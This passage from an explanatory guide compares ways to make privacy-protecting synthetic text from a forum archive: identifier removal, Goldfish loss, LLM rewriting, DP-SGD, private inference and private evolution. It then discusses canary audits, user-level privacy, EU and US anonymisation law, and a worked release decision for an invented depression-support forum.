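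Another method, called Goldfish, is meant to prevent exact copying during training. It leaves about one token in four out of the loss, so the model is not directly trained to predict those tokens. The preceding text determines which tokens are left out, so identical copies of a post have the same gaps. In the medical experiment, Qwen's chance of producing the medicine levelled off at 30–40% as the number of copies grew. That is roughly the rate expected if the method protected only names with a gap in them, because a name of three or four tokens has a 32–42% chance of having none. A phone number might leak in the same way. Neither method has much effect on style, since the model can still write new sentences in Dana's manner.

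### Rewriting

The medical experiment compared two instructions for the model's rewriting. The first was to paraphrase the text while preserving every medical fact. The second was to substitute plausible fictional details for any that were rare enough to identify the patient, and to leave common details unchanged.

When GPT-5.5 did the paraphrasing, the chance that a model fine-tuned on the result would output the patient's medicine was between one in a billion and one in a thousand. These figures understate the risk because the test prompt used the wording of the original record, which the fine-tuned model had never seen. In a printed example, the paraphrase still contained the patient's name, address, social security number and medicine, so publishing the paraphrases themselves would disclose all four.

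The instruction to replace rare details worked much better. For a typical canary, the model was no more likely to produce the medicine than if it had never trained on the records. There were exceptions, including a canary with 16 copies whose medicine the model produced 0.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 rewrote every copy separately and could leave the medicine in any of them, which is a reason to remove duplicates before rewriting.

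Replacing details can also make the records wrong. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's age from 29 to 42 and her coronary bypass to a different heart procedure. A much smaller rewriting model turned her normal pregnancy into an ectopic one. Errors like these could mislead someone studying treatments. The experiment might not have detected them, because it measured usefulness by how well the fine-tuned models predicted unseen records and medicine names.

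Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better, but neither more reasoning nor an extra summarising step consistently helped. The researchers also had a language model compare the original and rewritten records. Its privacy ratings agreed closely with the measured leaks (rank correlation 0.89), but the versions it rated highly for quality tended to produce less capable models.

Neither instruction mentioned style. To make Dana harder to recognise, the rewriting model would have to change her writing habits in all her posts. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Disguising the style of peer reviews made Desai and colleagues' attacks much less accurate, but Tari and Iamnitchi could still trace many posts that a model had rewritten in a famous writer's voice. There is also no guarantee that rewriting would protect her against a better attribution method.

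### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies each step of ordinary training:

1. Pick a random batch of posts and calculate a separate gradient for each post. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that post.
2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, scale it down to length C.
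3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Use the result to adjust the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

If g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for post i and B is the batch size, the model learns from

(1/B) · [ Σ g<sub>i</sub> · min(1, C/‖g<sub>i</sub>‖) + noise ],

where ‖g<sub>i</sub>‖ is the length of the gradient. The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC, so a larger σ gives more privacy.

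Suppose C and σ are both 1, and Dana's post has a gradient of length 8 because the model gave her phone number a low probability. Clipping reduces the length to 1. The noise in that direction is typically about as large, so an observer could not reliably tell whether the total included her post. But if 200 posts about leek rust have gradients pointing in the same direction, their clipped gradients can add up to as much as 200, while the noise stays at about 1. The model can therefore learn what many posts have in common without learning much from any one of them. This is also why private training needs large batches. The medical experiment used batches of about 512 records for private training and four for ordinary training.

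The running total matters because every step reveals a little more. If each of 1,000 steps had an ε of 0.01, adding them up would give 10. This overstates the loss, because the noise is unlikely to help an attacker at every step. A better formula for T steps, each with a cost of ε<sub>0</sub>, is

ε = ε<sub>0</sub> · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) + Tε<sub>0</sub>(e<sup>ε<sub>0</sub></sup> − 1).

With δ at one in 100,000, the total is about 1.6. Here δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and it should be less than one divided by the number of protected records. Modern accounting software often calculates lower totals, partly because each post appears in only some of the batches.

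That saving depends on how the program chooses its batches. The usual calculation assumes the program draws each post independently, but most programs shuffle the posts and work through them in order. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites research in which the true ε was up to four times the calculated one.

After training, the forum can generate any number of posts without increasing ε, provided it does not use the archive again. The guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

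### Private generation without training

The forum can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and add randomness while the model writes. In private inference, a program divides the real posts among many prompts, each with an instruction to write a similar post. The model calculates next-token probabilities for each prompt, and the program combines them to choose a token, limiting each prompt's influence and adding some randomness. It then adds that token to every prompt and repeats the process. If only one prompt in 100 contains Dana's phone number, the other 99 will outweigh it.

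Every token uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the output is small. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, about 1,000 private texts yield only about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. Some versions use less of the allowance by also running a public model that has not been given any of the private posts. If the public model predicts much the same next token, as any competent model would after "not holding my", the program uses that prediction and saves the allowance for places where the private posts make a difference.

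Private evolution produces synthetic posts without giving the writing model any of the private ones. The model first writes a pool of invented posts. For each real post, a program adds one vote to the invented post with the closest embedding. The program then adds noise to the vote counts, and the model writes variations on the posts with the highest counts. After several rounds, the pool broadly resembles the archive. Dana's phrases have no direct way into the text, because her posts affect only the vote counts. But somebody has to write suitable prompts without looking at the archive, and the method does poorly on subjects that the model can't already write about well.

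| | Private fine-tuning | Private inference | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the randomness goes | Gradients | Choice of each token | Vote counts |
| Access needed | The model's weights | Its token probabilities | Its text output |
| Best suited to | More than 10,000 private records | Quick trials with short texts | Fewer than 5,000 private records |
| Amount of output | Unlimited | Very small | Usually no more than the private collection |

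Private fine-tuning generally produces the best text when there is enough data and computing power.

### What ε promises and what audits find

The limit of e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) from the rare-feature test also applies to an attacker who knows everything in the archive except whether it includes one particular post. If we ignore δ and the attacker starts from even odds, their chance of being right is at most 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3, but the limit rises above 99.99% at ε = 10.

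Yet audits of models with an ε near 10 often find no leak. The medical experiment used ε = 8 for each record. For a canary with 64 copies, the simple rule for groups of records gives a limit of 64 × 8 = 512, which is too high to guarantee any useful privacy. Even so, the privately trained models had less than one chance in 100 billion of naming the medicine in a canary with that many copies, about the same as models that had never seen the records.

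The gap arises because the proof must cover the worst case. It assumes the most revealing possible record and an attacker who sees the weights after every training step. It also ignores some of the randomness in training, such as the model's starting weights. An attacker with only a published archive is much weaker. The gap may also be partly due to a poor choice of attack in the audit.

Models trained with the same ε can also leak very different amounts of private information. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compared versions of the same model fine-tuned on the same data with the same guarantee, with only settings such as the batch size and learning rate changed. The amount leaked varied drastically, and the settings that made a model more useful often made it leak more. A forum that tunes its generator for quality should therefore repeat the audit on the version it chooses.

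### One post or everything a person wrote

A guarantee for one record limits the effect of removing one post, while a guarantee for one user limits the effect of removing everything that person wrote. Converting a per-record guarantee into a per-user one makes it much weaker. The simple rule multiplies ε by the number of posts, so an ε of 1 per post becomes 300 for a member with 300 posts.

Protecting a user's writing style requires a user-level guarantee. If the generator can learn to write "tho" from any of Dana's 300 posts, removing one leaves 299 from which it can learn the same habit. Clipping limits the influence of each post, but their combined influence can far exceed what the noise was designed to hide. The generator could therefore satisfy a strict guarantee for every post and still learn Dana's style. With a strict user-level guarantee, text in her style would be almost as unlikely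 to appear as if she had never joined the forum.

The forum can train with this guarantee in two main ways. It can cap each member's posts and calculate the noise needed to hide that many posts, or it can draw members at random instead of posts and clip each member's combined gradient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports that in work by Charles and colleagues (2024), drawing members often gave better results for the same computing power, especially when members' data varied widely. But the well-known software libraries do not offer this method.

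User-level protection also needs more people. Private fine-tuning typically requires at least tens of thousands of protected units, and under a user-level guarantee each member is one unit. A forum with 5,000 members would probably be too small even with a million posts. The guarantee also rules out a faithful synthetic counterpart for each member, because Dana's would have to be almost indistinguishable from anyone else's.

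If Dana has two accounts and each has an ε of 1, her own ε is about 2. When another member quotes her, the post contains both people's writing. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) deal with such cases by counting a text towards everybody associated with it, then choosing as many texts as possible without taking anyone over the cap. Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) developed a version that works on very large collections.

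### Every method on the same records

The medical experiment also measured exposure by ranking the true medicine against 6,300 similar invented names. The maximum possible exposure is 12.62, and random ranking would give about 1.44.

| Method | Qwen: exposure | Qwen: true name ranked first | gpt-oss: exposure | gpt-oss: true name ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
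| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Identifiers removed | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Rare details replaced by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Private training, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Private training leaked least, but it produced models that were worse at predicting medical records than those from most other methods. Replacing rare details leaked almost as little, and the models were only slightly worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* therefore concludes that replacing rare details offers the best balance between privacy and performance. This depends on using a capable model to rewrite the text. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced the details, the Qwen model fine-tuned on the rewritten text still ranked 24%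 of the true names first.

The test may also overstate how well this method works. A strong model can probably flag "Mabsartinib" as an unusual medicine, but it may fail to detect that a remark about netting near Mill Road identifies somebody. A computer program generated the records, so they have no human authors whose style could leak, and the experiment provides no evidence about attribution.

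### What the text loses

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, measured how private training affects the text that models generate. They fine-tuned five models on book summaries, interviews about causes of death, and Reddit posts about mental health, without privacy and with ε at 10, 5 and 1.

They report that stronger privacy made the texts at least 77% shorter, at least 9% less grammatical and at least 10% less diverse. The figure for length is a mistake. In the mildest case, the average length fell from 145 tokens without privacy to 82 at ε = 1. The texts without privacy were 77% longer, which makes the private ones 43% shorter. The scores for three of the models give these ranges:

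| Measure | Fall from no privacy to ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| Average length | 43–83% |
| Grammar score | 9–40% |
| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 10–29% |

The grammar score, which counts the errors found by a checking program, is crude. Even the original book summaries scored only 0.26 out of 1. On a forum, such a program would count many of Dana's habits as errors, so a lower score would not show whether her style had survived.

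The loss matters more for some uses than others. Çano and Habernal trained classifiers on the synthetic texts. Accuracy at identifying a cause of death from an interview was 87–88% without differential privacy and 84–87% at ε = 1. Accuracy at identifying a book's genre from a summary fell from 31–40% to 9–10%. More than 95% of the interviews named the cause of death, whereas the summaries almost never named the genre, and there were 227 possible genres.

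Better training might reduce these losses. Çano and Habernal used batches of only 8 or 16 texts, although private training usually needs much larger ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes work by Tan and colleagues (2025), who gave a 140-million-parameter model a privately calculated list of the collection's topics. The model's text was as good as, or slightly better than, that of a privately trained model about ten times larger.

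### Secrets that involve other people

Brown and colleagues object that none of these methods fits the way people share private information. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's message to Charlie in the data, along with Bob's question to Alice about custody of her children, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it. A program cannot easily decide which text reveals such a secret.

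Identifier removal therefore works only for details with a fixed format and a clear meaning. Differential privacy can protect a secret without anyone recognising it, but the secret must stay within one record or one person's writing. If k people mention the secret, the limit rises from ε to kε. Yet a secret that many people know can be just as private, as the Panama Papers show. People also write about others who never agreed to it, as Dana does when she mentions her child. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to make fully public, and fine-tune on private text only for the use of the person it came from.

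*How to DP-fy Your Data* accepts much of this. A guarantee for each secret would be ideal but is unrealistic at present, because a program would have to find the boundaries that Brown and colleagues say are unclear. The guide replies that protection weakens gradually as a secret spreads. If five relatives discuss an illness and each has an ε of 1, the ε for the illness is still limited to 5, but that limit would allow an attacker starting from even odds to be right 99.3% of the time.

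The guide therefore recommends combining private training with identifier removal and audits. To test whether a model leaks secrets shared by a small group, an auditor can plant each canary several times as often as the cap on one person's posts allows. Brown and colleagues accept that the true leak is often smaller than the proven limit, and that private training is better for users than ordinary training. Their argument is strongest against telling members that their secrets are safe.

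This objection is weaker when user-level privacy is meant to protect style. Other members may quote Dana or gossip about her, but most of the evidence of how she writes is in her own posts.

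## Deciding whether the synthetic text may be released

In the European Union, whether a forum may publish its synthetic text depends mainly on whether the text is still personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data but does not apply to anonymous data.

### The three European tests

Since 2014, European regulators have treated a dataset as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link their records to other data about them, or infer information about them. If a dataset fails one of these tests, regulators examine the risk more closely.

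The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, updated the tests in July 2026. The update is still a draft and was open for comment until 30 October. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) defines a person's record as everything in the dataset known to relate to them, and requires that it not contain a unique combination of attributes. Synthetic posts grouped by account would probably fail this test, since no two members write the same 20 posts. The forum would then have to show that the unique records do not lead to real people.

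An inference counts only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, and depends on their data. In the EDPB's example, somebody who reads that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes green, but the statement contains nothing about Connor. An assessor can test whether an inference depends on a person's data by producing the dataset with and without their records and seeing whether the inference can be made from both versions. Counterfactual memorisation and differential privacy use the same comparison.

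The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the data. The text fails this test if an attack works on even one person, so a low average attack accuracy is not enough to pass. However, an attack counts only if the attacker has good reason to believe the result. The EDPB's example of an attack that does not count is one that infers the salaries of all of a company's employees but gets only one right, with no way to tell which. A forum should therefore check how often an attack's highest-confidence guesses are right.

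### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies a similar standard to models. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract that person's data from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be considered anonymous.

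The EDPB accepts that a model open to the public may need more testing than one only employees can use. A forum that publishes its generator as well as the synthetic archive must therefore also justify releasing the generator, which is harder because attacks on a model usually reveal more than attacks on the text it generates.

### Whose means of identification count

A text may identify its author to one reader but not to another. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this problem in EDPS v SRB (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning without the information needed to name who wrote them. Some commenters complained that nobody had told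 them about this.

The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind it. But the SRB's duty to inform commenters depended on what the SRB knew when it collected their comments, so it should have informed them even if the recipient could not identify them. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.

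According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), Deloitte also had to be unable to attribute the comments by other means, such as cross-checking. Comparing a comment with somebody's other writing seems to be a cross-check of this kind, although the case was not about stylometry.

If a forum publishes its archive openly, anyone may receive it. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues, investigative journalists and cybercriminals among the possible attackers. It warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

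### The position in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information that could be used to identify somebody would not necessarily count. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change in October 2026 and that the EDPB had also objected. The existing definition still applied, because negotiations on the final law could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

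The EDPB's draft mentions synthetic data only briefly, warning that an attacker could query it with known facts about a person to learn new ones. The draft sets no maximum AUC or attribution accuracy, and *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary, points out that it does not explain when to use differential privacy or synthetic data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, suggest synthetic data as a way for AI developers to collect less personal data, but synthetic text is not necessarily anonymous.

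Wrongly treating data as anonymous can be expensive. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous.

### The American approach

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) compares the EDPB's approach with two American laws, HIPAA and California's CCPA.

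HIPAA covers organisations such as hospitals and health insurers, but usually not peer-support forums. Under HIPAA, an organisation can de-identify records by removing 18 types of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify somebody. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. A synthetic post could arguably meet the first standard while keeping its author's style.

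The CCPA covers larger businesses and certain others. Under the Act, data counts as de-identified only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer, and if the business publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds recipients by contract. Contracts are thus part of the legal definition, whereas the EDPB treats them only as a supplement to technical protection.

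### From test results to legal questions

Under the European approach, each kind of test result raises its own legal question.

| Test result | Legal question | Evidence to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Copied identifiers | Does the text identify somebody directly? | Every match, including those with held-out records |
| Detectable membership | Can somebody infer that a person's writing was in the source? | The attack's most confident guesses, and what membership reveals |
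| Traceable authors | Can somebody link a post to other writing by the same person? | Results for each author, using all of their released posts |

The EDPB regards a dataset containing a person's name, email address or phone number as so clearly personal that the three tests are unnecessary. Phantom disclosures are harder to classify because they reveal nothing about the source, but the forum should remove them too.

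### Why membership alone can harm

The EDPB gives the example of an anonymised dataset about a rowing club. If somebody can infer that Alex's data was in it, they learn that Alex belongs to the club. If the dataset came from a mental-health forum, the same inference would suggest that Alex has a mental illness, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

How much an attack reveals depends on what the attacker already suspects, so members already under suspicion are most at risk. Suppose a test flags 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of other people. If an employer thinks there is a 5% chance that an employee used the forum, a positive result raises that chance to 61%. For a stranger with a one in 10,000 chance of being a member, a positive result raises it to only 0.3%.

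### Posts that members have since deleted

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent an organisation relied on. This right does not cover truly anonymous text. But if somebody can still trace a synthetic post to its author, deleting the original leaves personal data in the archive.

What the forum can do depends on when the member deletes the post:

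- Before generation, the forum can leave the post out.
- After generation but before release, it can discard the synthetic version if a model reworded each post separately. A fine-tuned generator has no single output to discard, so the forum may have to retrain it and generate the archive again.
- After an open release, the forum can correct its own copy but cannot recall everyone else's. If the text is personal data, the GDPR may require reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about the request.

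The forum needs the original post to search for copies of it, so it should search before erasing the post. Clicking "delete" is not always a formal request for erasure, but a cautious forum would treat it as one.

### A release decision for an invented forum

Lantern, a support forum for people with depression, is invented, as are the figures in this example. A university wants to study how Lantern's members describe the side effects of their medicines.

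Lantern first needs a legal basis for making the synthetic text, because the process uses personal data even if the result is anonymous. Using health data also requires a specific exemption, such as explicit consent. Lantern recruits 8,000 members who have each written at least 40 posts. They consent to publication of the synthetic text if it is anonymous, and otherwise only to access by approved researchers.

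Lantern randomly assigns 4,000 members to the training half and holds out the others. A language model rewords 20 posts by each member of the training half, and Lantern releases nothing based on the held-out half. Before running any tests, it sets two pass marks:

1. In a search for rare features, the training half must not have significantly more matches than the held-out half.
2. For each of 500 randomly chosen members in the training half, an attributor must trace no more than two of the 20 synthetic posts to the right person. The attributor learns from the members' other posts after the same generator has reworded them.

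If guesses were spread evenly over the 500 candidates, about one member in 100,000 would fail the second test by chance.

| Result | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features matched: training / held-out | 9 / 8 | 6 / 7 |
| Posts traced to the right member | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Members with three or more posts traced | 41 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Most posts traced for one member | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

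The first generator passes the copying test because fewer than 13 of its 17 matches came from the training half, and 13 is the minimum for significance at the 5% level. Staff still read and remove all 17. The generator clearly fails the attribution test. The attributor also traced one member's posts almost every time, which the average of 6% does not show.

Lantern changes the instructions so that the model writes every post in the same plain style and replaces rare personal details. Lantern then repeats both tests, because a change that disguises style could introduce copying. It runs the attribution test on 500 members it has not tested before.

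The second generator also passes the copying test and hides authors much better, but five of the 500 members sampled still fail. That suggests about 40 failures among all 4,000 members, so removing the five would not be enough. Even if nobody had failed, a sample of this size could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 24 members.

Lantern now has three options. It rejects open release because that would let anyone attempt the attack, including a former partner who has years of a member's messages.

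Under controlled access, approved researchers would read the text on a secure system. They could not copy it out or bring in other writing for comparison, and they would sign a contract not to identify anyone. These restrictions make an attack less likely, but the EDPB does not consider them enough on their own to make data anonymous. Lantern therefore still treats the text as personal data and relies on its members' consent.

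Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google click data that it called highly unique. Lantern does not rely on this case to support a more relaxed view, because the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote that the measures in that case might not be sufficient elsewhere.

The last option is to release no text. Lantern would have to do this if the members had not consented to researchers' access or if no secure system were available. It would also be the better choice if the university needed only a table of how often members mention each side effect. But the researchers need to study the wording, so Lantern chooses controlled access.

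### Rerunning until a test passes

If Lantern keeps adjusting its generator and retesting until no member fails, a leaky generator may pass by luck. If its chance of passing each test is 20%, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 67%. Repeated testing can also fit the generator to one attributor's weaknesses.

The forum can reasonably change a generator after a failed test, as long as it does not use the same test both to choose the final version and to prove that version safe. It should fix the pass marks in advance and report every version it tested. It should also keep some members and at least one attributor out of development and use them only once, on the final version. If that version fails, the forum needs new members for the next final test.

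### What the published record should state

Opinion 28/2024 asks for documentation of who tested a model, when, how and with what results. The EDPB also points out that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. A record for synthetic text should therefore list the attacks that the forum did not try. Lantern's might contain these entries:

| Item | Lantern's entry |
|---|---|
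| Versions tested | Two, with full results for both |
| Attackers tried | A reader with only the synthetic text; somebody with a member's other forum posts and access to the generator |
| Attackers not tried | Somebody with a member's private messages; a friend who recognises events; an AI agent that searches the web; a membership inference attack using a proxy model |
| Worst-affected members | Five of 500 had three or more posts traced; the highest count was six of 20 |
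| Form of release | Approved researchers on a secure system |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner after a data leak or a new kind of attack |

Lantern should not describe this text as "anonymous" or "de-identified", because the EDPB says organisations should avoid such labels if people can still be identified. "Reworded posts, treated as personal data" would be accurate. The EDPB also recommends reassessing periodically, since attacks improve and more outside information becomes available.

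The public record should not identify the worst-affected members or describe them in enough detail for an attacker to target them. Lantern should tell those members privately and let them withdraw their posts before the researchers get access.
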